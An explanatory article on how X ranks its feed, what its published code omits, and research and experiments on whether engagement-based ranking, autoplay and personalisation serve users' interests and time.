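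The variety step deals with the six posts about the same football match. It uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical method for choosing a set of items that are individually good and different from one another. In the standard version, the joint value of two posts is multiplied by 1 − s², where s is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated posts keep their full joint value, but near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 keep only 19% of it, so pairing one of them with a different post is usually better. X balances score against variety with a setting between 0, which gives variety the most weight, and 1, which gives score the most weight. In August the setting was 0.65.

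X selects 50 posts in order to show 35, because some will fail a last round of checks for things such as spam and violence. It runs 26 of its checks only on posts from strangers. These are strict enough to remove some harmless posts by mistake, which matters less when the user never chose to follow the author. X can therefore show a post to the author's followers but hide it from everyone else.

Advertisements go in last. X's software sorts the ranked posts by whether an advertiser would be comfortable appearing beside them, then places ads only next to suitable ones. This can move a high-scoring post lower on the screen because X needs a suitable post to put next to an ad.

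### What X has not published

The August release still has large gaps. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, says the release leaves out the trained model that X uses, the instructions for the AI that classifies posts, the advertising auction and the method for building each user's history. X has also replaced several of the cut-off scores for harmful content with the dummy value 9.99.

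The most important part missing from X's public code is the full trained model. The code shows that a predicted reply is worth 5, but not which posts the model predicts people will reply to. X has released a small version that outsiders can run to learn how the parts fit together, but it cannot show what the full model would do with a particular user's history. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X's servers run the published code with the published settings.

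John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the January release "redacted" and said it was no use for an audit, Engadget reported. The weights have since filled one of the gaps he complained about, but they do not solve a problem raised by an expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026). He argued that if a model learns from likes, replies and reposts, and angry political posts attract more of these, it can favour such posts without any instruction in the code to do so. Reading the code may therefore not reveal a political lean in the feed.

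Even a complete copy of the code would not show how large an effect a rule has. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that this could multiply the posts' audience by less than two or more than four, depending on the user and the post. Measuring the effect requires an experiment on real feeds, like the one by Gauthier and colleagues.

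According to Slashdot, X users who have posted at least ten times in a month can now download a file showing whether X has put any labels on their account or posts. This helps users who wonder why their audience has shrunk, but the file contains only totals.

### What language models have changed

Large language models have changed ranking in two ways. X borrowed a design from Grok-1 and uses it to treat a person's actions as a sequence, much as a chatbot treats words. Platforms can also now use a language model to work out what a post is about, as Meta does with public Instagram posts.

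Older recommender systems relied mostly on who engaged with a post. If people who liked baking videos also liked a new clip, the system would show it to more of them without analysing what was in it. This works well once a few hundred people have reacted, but it is little help in the first minutes. A language model can identify a post's subject, tone and humour before anyone has seen it. The description is the same for every viewer, so the company needs to produce it only once per post, which takes much less computation than running a large model afresh for each person who opens the app.

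If a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, better descriptions of the posts mainly make those predictions more accurate, without changing the feed's purpose. A language model may distinguish a patient video about sourdough from a furious one, but the weights still determine which kind of reaction counts for more.

X also uses its language model, Grok, to label posts that appear to push people into replying, sharing or clicking. According to the code that Mick read, X then ignores the predicted replies when it scores a post labelled as pushing for replies. If the parking complaint ended with "Reply if you're sick of this too", it could lose the 0.25 it gained from replies and fall from 0.305 to 0.055. Mick thought the rule was probably active but could not confirm it, because the final switch was missing from the public code.

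The transformer cannot easily tell a shameless request for replies from a good question by itself, because it predicts whether someone will reply, and replies to both look the same in the data. A language model can read the request. But this gives the model's judgement of what counts as bait a lot of influence, and X has not published the model's instructions.

### AI-generated posts as candidates

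AI can also make the posts, and it can produce videos far faster than people can film them. A feed still shows only a few dozen posts at a time, so the main effect is that more candidates compete for each place.

Scoring more posts should raise the top post's predicted engagement, though with diminishing returns. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 posts would on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. Ten times as many posts would raise the top score by only about 0.6 standard deviations. Actual engagement would rise by less than that, because predictions contain errors, and a larger pool makes it more likely that the model has overrated the top post.

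Generated videos could make a bigger difference where there is little to choose from. A search can only return posts that exist, and someone who wants videos in her own language about restoring 1950s tractors may soon run out. Generated videos could give her more to watch, but they could equally show tractors that nobody ever built.

Video generators also make it easier to test the ranking system. Someone who spends a day filming usually posts one version of a video, while someone using a generator can post fifty, see which ones the feed shows most, and make more like those. X applies its penalty for repeated authors to each account separately, so spreading the versions over several accounts would avoid it. The variety step would catch some of them if they looked alike. X has also built a rule that would show only the best-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image, but Mick found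 that it was switched off, and it might not catch fifty slightly different videos anyway.

None of the weights that Foreground Digital lists depends on whether a person or a program made the post. An AI-generated video that viewers are likely to watch and share can get into the feed in the same way as any other video. X does apply a 30-day label called "llm slop" to some AI-written replies.

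## Why predicted engagement can differ from what users want

X's formula has no term for whether a user will be glad to have seen a post. A company that ranks posts by predicted engagement uses people's behaviour to infer what they want, as the judge in the Meta case did, and there are good reasons to do so.

A user knows her own tastes, mood and plans for the evening better than any engineer or regulator could. She draws on that knowledge when she watches one video to the end and skips the next. Watching also takes up her time, whereas she can tell a researcher that she loves documentaries without watching any. Every scroll produces data, while few people fill in surveys. Anyone who wants to overrule her behaviour must find another way to decide what she ought to see, and she might well resent that.

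People often do things they would rather not do, a complaint that *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) traces back to St Paul. The paper identifies two assumptions behind the argument that engagement reflects benefit: that a single scale measures how much good each option would do a user, and that she always picks the highest option on it. If both were true, a system that predicted engagement well would also predict benefit, and longer visits would mean happier users.

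### Two selves sharing one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how engagement can conflict with what users want. They assume the platform only wants to make its users happy, so advertising causes none of the problems in the model. They compare the platform to a kind host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would move the bowl.

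In the model, an impulsive self and a deliberate self share control of the user. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether the user stays. The deliberate self, which also decides whether the user opens the app, looks ahead and allows for the impulsive self's habits.

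Suppose the woman from the bus stop has now seen everything she wanted to see. After each video, there is a probability p that the impulsive self carries her on to another. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the feed. Counting from the last video she wanted, the average run of videos is:

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the run is 2 videos long, and at p = 0.9 it is 10. She wanted only one video in each run, so she watches 1 unwanted video at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9. The formula has no term for how good the videos are, so the number of extra views depends only on p.

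A whole visit also includes the videos she did want. After each of these, she wants another with probability q, so she wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Each one is worth v to her, and W is the value she would have got from spending the same time on something else.

average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Each unwanted video makes the visit longer and reduces its benefit, because the user gets nothing from the video and gives up W to watch it. The table uses invented values of v = 3 and W = 1.

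| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull at all | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

The last two feeds both lengthen the average visit from 9 videos to 14, but one nearly eliminates the benefit she gets from the app and the other more than doubles it. An engineer who sees only the length of visits cannot tell the two feeds apart.

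If p rises a little further, to 0.91, the net benefit falls below zero and the deliberate self stops opening the app. Visits are longest, at about 15 videos, just before that happens. A team that kept raising p because visits were getting longer would reduce the app's net benefit to her to zero, then lose her without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

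In the model, a user comes back whether her net benefit is 1 or 16, so her return shows little about how much she benefits. The same is true of the woman who keeps an app for her sister's messages.

Moreish videos can also be good ones. Suppose that in the feed with q = 0.8, the value of each wanted video rises with p, from 3 at p = 0 to 3.4 at p = 0.5 and 3.72 at p = 0.9. The net benefit then rises from 10 to 11 before falling to 4.6, while visits keep getting longer. A company that kept increasing engagement could therefore make its users better off at first and then worse off, and its visit data would not show when the change happened.

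The model assumes that what the user's deliberate self wants is what's good for her. Someone could reasonably say that an hour of silly videos was just what she needed, whatever she had planned. If each unwanted video gave her half the benefit she would have got elsewhere, her loss from watching nine would be 4.5 instead of 9. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habit, since nothing she watches in the model changes what she will want later. They prove that more engagement doesn't always mean more benefit, even on a well-meaning platform, but we would need data to know how often the two differ.

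### What a platform can learn from a visit

Besides measuring how long visits last, a company can survey people after short and long visits and compare the answers. If p is higher than q, very long visits are mostly long because of unwanted videos, so satisfaction falls with length beyond a certain point. If q is higher than p, satisfaction eventually rises with length.

A platform can also count how often people come back. In the model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so a change that makes visits longer but less frequent is a warning sign. By this standard, the 0.15% rise in Instagram sessions that Meta reported is better evidence of improvement than extra minutes would be, though it is still imperfect because people also open apps out of habit or to see a link a friend sent.

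Changing a feed's design can also give clues about how moreish its content is. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding a pause. People who still want to watch will continue after it, but those watching on impulse may leave, so many departures suggest a moreish feed. Similarly, if a company switches on autoplay and views of celebrity gossip rise much more than views of science videos, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

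Offering more choice can also leave users worse off. When a user picks her next video from a set of thumbnails, a larger set gives her deliberate self better options but is also more likely to include one that tempts her impulsive self. If each thumbnail has an independent 10% chance of tempting it, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two thumbnails and 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Kleinberg and colleagues found that the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though they also constructed a case where it was lower.

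### Temptation and the alternatives

Kleinberg and colleagues ask how long a user stays. Anwar and colleagues ask which item she picks, and they give every item two values. Enrichment is what she gets out of it, and temptation is how strongly it attracts her at the moment of choosing. She picks the item with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ (lambda) is the weight she gives to enrichment, from 0 to 1. She can also decline everything on the screen and do something else. The table shows a hypothetical evening for a user whose λ is 0.25.

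| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a novel (off the app) | 6 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Cooking lesson | 7 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Prank video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |

If the app recommends only the documentary, she reads her novel and gets a value of 6. If it recommends only the cooking lesson, she watches that and gets 7. If it adds the prank video to either, she watches the prank video and gets 2. An extra recommendation can therefore take away most of the value of her evening, contrary to the usual account, in which it can't do much harm because she is free to ignore it.

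The most worthwhile item on an app can be the wrong one to recommend if the user won't watch it. One researcher ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, from a DVD-by-post service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. If a recommender system had assumed from the order that the researcher would watch such films at home, it would have filled the queue with more long epics.

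Anwar and colleagues therefore propose recommending whichever item brings the most enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user turns it down. In a test on 1,000 simulated users, this method did better than ranking by clicks, by ratings or by enrichment alone. Ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when the activities away from the app were tempting but did users little good, because a cat video, for example, kept users away from online gambling.

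In these simulations, the researchers decided in advance how much good each item did. A second test used real film ratings, but they had to assume that the ratings measured enrichment and simulate the users' choices. They say the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram. On a scrolling feed, a person has more or less consumed a post by the time she has seen it, so she has little chance to turn it down.

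### Training the feed

A user who knows all this could try to train the feed by refusing to engage with tempting posts. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead the user would have to plan for this to be worth doing. In Shirali's example, a woman opens a music app at work because she wants calm music. She also likes a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening longer. The app earns more when people listen longer, and most other users do want to hear the singer.

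Say a calm track is worth 10 to her and a song by the singer is worth 8. If she refuses the song, she loses 8 now. In return the app learns what she is after, and each later recommendation is worth 2 more than it would have been. She needs more than four later recommendations to make up the loss, so she has to look more than five ahead, counting the present one. The general rule is:

planning horizon > value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item)

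If the singer's songs were worth 5, a horizon of just over two would be enough, but if they were worth 9, it would have to be more than ten. The user therefore has to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one she wants, because each refusal then gives up a lot for a small gain. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts whatever the system is built to favour. This weakens the advice to train a feed by clicking carefully, since a sensible user may still find that each single refusal isn't worthwhile.

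A button for showing disinterest helps, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Suppose the singer holds the listener's attention for twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1. She can listen to some of the singer's songs and press the button to make her wishes clear. The horizon she needs drops from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The effort makes the signal believable, because people who want the singer have no reason to press the button.

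Shirali's result is purely theoretical and assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system correctly infers their strategies. The rule above applies only when the system's predictions mostly reflect people with other tastes. If enough users wanted calm music at work, the app would be much easier to steer.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension that participants installed collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether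 they wanted to see tweets like each one.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher. Participants answered the questions about political sides only for tweets they had marked as political.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
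| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Strength of political leaning | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking showed people much angrier tweets, especially about politics, and reading them left people with a slightly worse opinion of their political opponents. The participants had chosen who to follow, but those choices alone do not explain the extra anger. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since a platform needs people to come back.

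The last row of the table is the most direct evidence of what users want. Overall, they preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological selection by only 0.06 SD, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

These averages come from crowd workers who were younger than Twitter users in general and leaned more towards the Democrats. They judged about twenty tweets one after another, unlike in ordinary scrolling, and may have grown tired. The chronological feed also depends partly on the ranking, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The study may therefore understate how much difference the ranking makes.

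### Replying to what one dislikes

Milli and colleagues did not test which kind of engagement was responsible. A later study of X points to replies. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. 404 Media reported that the fieldwork took place in September and October 2024 and that the researchers matched the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant filled in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds, and the researchers rated the values the posts expressed.

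Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the posts that X's ranking was more likely to promote tended to clash with them. According to 404 Media's account, people mostly liked and reposted things and got more of the same. The clash appeared when they replied, and replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university institute that helped to fund the research, therefore explains the clash too broadly by saying that users engage more with content they disagree with.

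Even this small share can matter because a reply can count for much more than a like. If 6.8% of a user's interactions were replies and the rest were likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the points under Twitter's April 2023 weights. This is only a rough guide, since X may have changed its weights by the time of the study. But it shows how a ranking system can learn mainly from something people seldom do.

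The pattern was stronger for Democrats. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers wrote that promoted posts were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats, who also object more than Republicans to the posts they reply to. Epstein spoke more cautiously to 404 Media, saying that X might simply have more right-wing content or that Democrats might be more willing to argue with it.

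The study is observational, so it cannot prove that replying caused the clash. The researchers' explanation fits well with what Bier said about angry replies, and if it is right, X's later bonus for replies between friends should have weakened the effect. Replies are also ambiguous in a way that neither self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model captures. A woman who answers a post she finds cruel may have thought carefully and acted on her values, having decided that someone ought to object, but the system counts her reply as a sign that she wants more cruel posts.

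### Wanting good sources and reading bad ones

People can also engage with news that falls short of their own standards of quality. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this in Americans aged 18 to 24. They used a mock-up of social media to see which posts participants engaged with, and judged quality by the company NewsGuard's ratings of news sources. They then interviewed 20 people who said they wanted reliable information but had engaged with unreliable posts.

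The interviewees mostly blamed the gap between their words and their behaviour on the algorithm, which they said put engagement ahead of quality. They may be partly right, but this is also the more flattering explanation, and they had made the choices in the mock-up themselves. The researchers left out people who showed no such gap, so the study cannot measure how common it is. The next part of the study is more useful. Each participant designed a news feed for an invented person, and they considered the results better in quality and more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. They weighed accuracy and variety against what the invented person would find entertaining or relevant, so even on reflection they thought a feed should be fun to read.

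### Where behaviour is a good guide

Much of this evidence is compatible with behaviour usually being informative about what users want. Likes and reposts on X broadly matched people's values. Twitter's ranking came out slightly ahead overall, even when Milli and colleagues judged it by what users said. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users if nothing in the feed is very moreish and all the posts are worth about the same. They compare such a feed to a bowl of salad, which a host can safely refill.

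There is also experimental evidence that people gain from personalised rankings. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024), Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov used a large field experiment to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) report in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the personalised rankings produced substantial but uneven gains compared with showing everyone the bestsellers first.

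This is good evidence that knowing people's tastes helps them find things, but weaker evidence in favour of a feed that maximises engagement. A bestseller list is the same for everyone, so it is easy to improve on for people with unusual tastes. Someone buying a product also sees a price, which gives them a reason to stop and think, whereas the next video is free and may start by itself. Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from people's choices, which assumes that those choices reveal what people want. If temptation drove some of the choices, the estimate would count giving in to it as a gain.

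A feed can be personalised without maximising engagement. A platform could use everything it knows about a user to predict which posts she would be glad to have seen, and her feed would be just as personalised.

### Whether to believe what people say

Surveys, like behaviour, can give a misleading picture of what users want. People like to look thoughtful, so they may tell a researcher they want balanced reporting even if they wouldn't read it. Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for someone else partly to reduce this problem. This probably helped, though people may also choose worthier material for others than they would tolerate themselves.

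Users' wish to look good could account for some of the results from Twitter. If people are reluctant to admit that they like angry political tweets, they will rate the ranked feed lower because it contains more of them, so comparing the two feeds doesn't remove the bias. But this bias is unlikely to explain all the results. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, the new selection was less hostile mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before, which would be unlikely if participants had been trying to impress the researchers.

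Surveys can also favour different recommendations depending on whether they ask about enjoyment or time well spent. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt that their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The company therefore also faced a trade-off between getting more clicks and keeping people willing to return.

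Anwar and colleagues treat both ratings and choices as mixtures of enrichment and temptation, but they give enrichment more weight in ratings because people usually stop to think before they rate something. Their simulations assumed a typical weight on enrichment of about 0.75 for ratings and 0.25 for choices. The idea behind these figures is sensible, because an answer given after some thought should be a better guide to what a person values than a reflex, though it will still contain some vanity and wishful thinking.

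Surveys also have the practical weakness of producing far less data than behaviour does, since nobody will answer questions about every post. A platform that uses them has to work out from a small number of answers which kinds of engagement tend to go with satisfaction, then apply that to all other posts. It may find, for example, that a like indicates satisfaction with most posts, but a reply does so only between friends.

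Some actions are better evidence than others of what users want on reflection. Watching a video to the end takes no decision if it started automatically. Setting a reminder to take a break takes some thought, and users have little apparent reason to do it to impress a company. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms should count how many people turn on such reminders. If the number rises as a feed becomes more engaging, users would probably rather not have spent the extra time on it.

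## How feed design changes the time people spend

The woman at the bus stop may stay on an app because its ranking software has found her another good baking video. She may also stay because of the interface, which is everything she sees and touches on the screen, if the next video starts before she has thought about leaving. Or she may stay because her friends use the app and she would feel left out without it. Changing one of these does little about the others. A chronological feed can still scroll forever, and someone who switches off autoplay still has friends who talk about what they saw on Instagram.

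### Feeds without a last page

A newspaper has a last page and a television programme has closing credits, and people often stop there. Many websites used to make readers click a link at the bottom of each page to see more. Infinite scroll removes that stopping point by fetching more posts before the user reaches the end of the ones on her phone.

Autoplay starts a video without the user pressing anything. TikTok does this as soon as the app opens, according to Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling*, in which one of the researchers calls effortlessness the "prerequisite" for everything else that keeps people there. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, autoplay gives the user's deliberate self fewer moments to consider whether to leave.

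Notifications work when the app is closed. A message on the lock screen says that her sister has posted a photograph, she taps it, and afterwards she is one swipe away from the feed. A simple formula separates this from the other two features:

time per day = visits per day × average length of a visit

Infinite scroll and autoplay should mainly make visits longer, while notifications should mainly add visits. Someone who opens an app five times a day for ten minutes spends 50 minutes on it. If notifications prompt five more visits of four minutes each, she spends 70 minutes, but her average visit falls to seven minutes. A researcher who measured only the length of visits would wrongly conclude that notifications had reduced her use.

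Many users notice that these features affect them. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users. Autoplay and recommendations were the main features that made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. But a feature can annoy people without taking up much of their time, so measuring its effect on time spent requires an experiment.

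### Netflix without autoplay

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) isolated the effect of autoplay on Netflix viewing. When an episode reaches its credits, Netflix shows a button for the next one and starts it after five seconds unless the viewer has turned autoplay off. In the summer of 2023, the study recruited 76 American subscribers and had a random half of them turn it off, so they had to press the button to continue. A browser extension checked the setting. After at least ten days, everyone requested their viewing records from Netflix, and the researchers compared each person's viewing during the experiment with their viewing over the previous six months.

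Netflix sessions were about 18 minutes shorter without autoplay, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*. The how-to site Gadget Hacks reports that daily viewing fell by 21 minutes, that people opened Netflix as often as before, and that the gap between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds. A longer gap would lengthen a session, if anything, so people must have been stopping sooner. One viewer said that pressing the button three times had made it obvious that this was the third episode.

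The participants were regular viewers who had never turned autoplay off, so they may have had more to gain from turning it off than most subscribers. They also knew which setting had changed. Both groups knew that researchers would see their viewing, but only one had a new reason to think about autoplay. Thinking about it may have produced some of the 18-minute effect, and that part might have faded after a month or two.

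The 18-minute figure doesn't carry over to social media. A viewer who declines one more episode may save most of an hour, whereas someone watching 20-second videos would have to skip 54 of them to save 18 minutes. The controls also differ. TikTok users swipe to get the next video, which the Netflix researchers say could count as a form of consent. A feed already has a possible stopping point every few seconds, but swiping past it takes so little effort that it may not feel like a decision. But on social media too, a small obstacle at the right moment can shorten a visit by far more time than the obstacle itself takes.

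Two small trials come closer to social media, but their results are less clear-cut. *I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted* (2020) tested two changes to Facebook. When people used the site without the newsfeed, their average visit fell from 72 seconds to 56, but their total daily time did not clearly fall. That comparison included only 14 people, one of whom had mostly been using Facebook to message friends. Another group kept the feed but got reminders of their goals, and they made fewer and shorter visits and spent less time on Facebook each day.

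In *SwitchTube* (2026), 46 people tried three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos, each for a week. One opened with recommendations, another with a search box, and the third let people switch between the two. The median participant watched for longer with search (145 minutes) than with recommendations (117 minutes) or the switch (107 minutes). However, participants normally watched YouTube on their phones for a median of 87 minutes a day, or about ten hours a week, so the new app accounted for only a small part of their viewing. They could have used it for videos they had in mind and gone back to the ordinary app to browse.

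### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The evidence on ranking comes from much larger experiments. Before the 2020 American election, academics and Meta's own researchers randomly assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Guess and colleagues published the results in Science in 2023. The rest of each app worked as usual, including infinite scroll and notifications.

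Guess told Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that people spent less time on both apps and engaged less with what they saw. Since none of the stopping points had changed, the fall must have come from the change in the posts and their order. Meta's ranking had been increasing time and engagement, as Meta intended.

Switching away from the ranked feed also changed which posts people saw. Posts from groups took up more of the feed. Political news rose from about 6% of what people saw, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources nearly doubled from less than 3%. People saw less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and more from moderate or mixed sources. The ranked feed had therefore been limiting politics and unreliable sources while favouring people who agreed with the user. Someone who switched to see fewer like-minded posts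 would have to accept more misinformation.

The researchers also surveyed participants about their political attitudes, knowledge and self-reported behaviour, and with a couple of exceptions found effects they could not distinguish from zero. Guess offered several possible reasons. Three months is long for an experiment but short compared with the decade or more that some participants had already spent on Facebook. Politics made up little of either feed, and people also learn about it from television and from each other. The changes in content may also have had opposing effects. The null result is therefore good evidence that a few months of chronological order has little effect on adults' politics during an election campaign, but weaker evidence about the effects of the years of ranking that came before.

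In another experiment, the same collaboration removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and people again spent less time on Facebook. This helps explain why Zuckerberg hesitated in 2020 to give predicted reshares less weight across the whole feed. Participants also became slightly worse at recognising recent news events, because reshares had supplied most of the political news they saw on Facebook, including news from reliable outlets.

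Grossmann asked whether falling use meant that critics were wrong about what people want to see. Guess replied that it is hard to separate users from the algorithm they respond to. He also thought that other changes to ranking might leave users more satisfied without reducing their time on a platform so much. A chronological feed is only one alternative, and researchers picked it partly because it was simple to describe.

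### Random posts in India

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a more drastic change with an Indian app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. She calls it TipTop to keep the company anonymous. In February 2023, the app took about 2 million randomly chosen users off personalised ranking for the rest of the year and kept 6 million others on it for comparison. Users in both groups had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one. This avoids a weakness of the Meta and Netflix experiments, whose volunteers may have differed from other users or paid closer attention to their own behaviour.

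TipTop normally represents each user by an embedding, much as X does. For users in the test group, the software replaced this embedding with random numbers scattered around the average for all users. The feed therefore ignored what each person had liked before, though posts with broad appeal may still have had an advantage. The result measures the effect of tailoring the feed to each user, and a feed with no selection at all might have done worse.

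Kalra studied about 232,000 active users who read Hindi. In the first month, those on the random feed spent 35% less time on the app, a fall of 2.5 hours from almost seven. They viewed only 14% fewer posts, 212 instead of 247, so they spent about a quarter less time per post, probably because they were scrolling quickly past more of them.

Kalra estimated that giving everyone a random feed would cost TipTop about 4 million rupees in advertising revenue in the first month. She based this on the fall in posts, which was the smaller fall. The loss is small, at less than $50,000, because TipTop charges advertisers only about half a rupee per thousand views. The same fall would cost a platform with American ad prices far more.

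The loss of personalisation affected people unevenly. The fifth of users who had seen the most abusive posts beforehand viewed 23% fewer posts, while the fifth who had seen the fewest did not cut back. In a later survey, those who had seen the most abuse also reported spending more time on other platforms. Some of the 35% therefore moved to other apps, so the effect on total screen time was probably smaller. The same problem affects any measurement of time on a single app, including the almost 50% that Reels added on Instagram.

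In both of these experiments, ranking kept people on an app for longer, and Gauthier and colleagues found higher engagement among people who switched to X's algorithmic feed. The size of the effect depends heavily on what replaces the ranking, and it is much smaller when a company compares its current system with a slightly older one. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment in which some Netflix subscribers got about two months' worth of improvements to recommendations and others did not. The improvements raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. The paper compares this with an estimate that going back to the leading method of ten years ago would cut such days by 4%, about twenty times as much.

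Even 4% is far below Kalra's 35%, but the figures measure different things. A Netflix subscriber who watches for one hour instead of three still counts as having watched that day. She can also search for a film she has heard of or continue a series, whereas people on TipTop hardly ever search. Even an old recommender system still tailors its suggestions to her. Most of the gain in time spent may come from having any decent personalised ranking, with each later improvement adding a little.

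### Habit and self-control

None of these experiments shows whether people wanted to spend the extra time. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) summarise an experiment they designed to find out. They use an economist's definition of addiction, which combines habit formation, where using something today makes a person use more of it later, with a self-control problem, where she uses more than she would have chosen in advance.

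Increasing use and regret can occur separately. Someone who practises the piano every day may play more each month and be delighted about it, while someone else may regret a slice of cake every Friday but never eat more than one. The definition also avoids a medical argument, since the main American manual of mental disorders includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction.

In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. More than half felt they used their phones too much. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, and about 42% wanted no change.

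To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If past use had no effect on present use, they should have returned to their old level as soon as the payments ended. Instead the effect shrank but did not vanish, as one would expect if a habit had weakened.

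The researchers told participants about the payments three weeks before the payments began, which also let them check whether people anticipate their own habits. Anyone who understood that using less now would make it easier to use less later had a reason to cut back early and earn more. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song concluded in the original paper that people take little account of habit formation.

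To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits on each app, starting the next day. In this group, 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone who always sticks to their plans would have no use for such limits, so the simplest explanation is that people expected to be tempted to use the apps more than they planned.

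Habit makes a self-control problem worse, and a simplified example shows how. Suppose temptation by itself adds 30 minutes a day to someone's use, and every extra minute in one month leads to another 0.3 minutes in the next. The extra time then builds up to:

30 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + …) = 30/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 43 minutes a day

The researchers built a more detailed model and used the experiment to estimate its parameters. They calculated that people would spend 31% less time on the apps, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This estimate is the source of the common claim that about a third of social media use is due to addiction.

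The 31% estimate is less certain than the experimental results because the experiment did not eliminate anyone's self-control problems. The time limits removed less than half of the 48 minutes. Limits would be expected to fall short, because people set them too high if they underestimate temptation, and many participants could override them. But the size of the remaining gap comes from the model, so it depends on how accurately the model describes people's behaviour.

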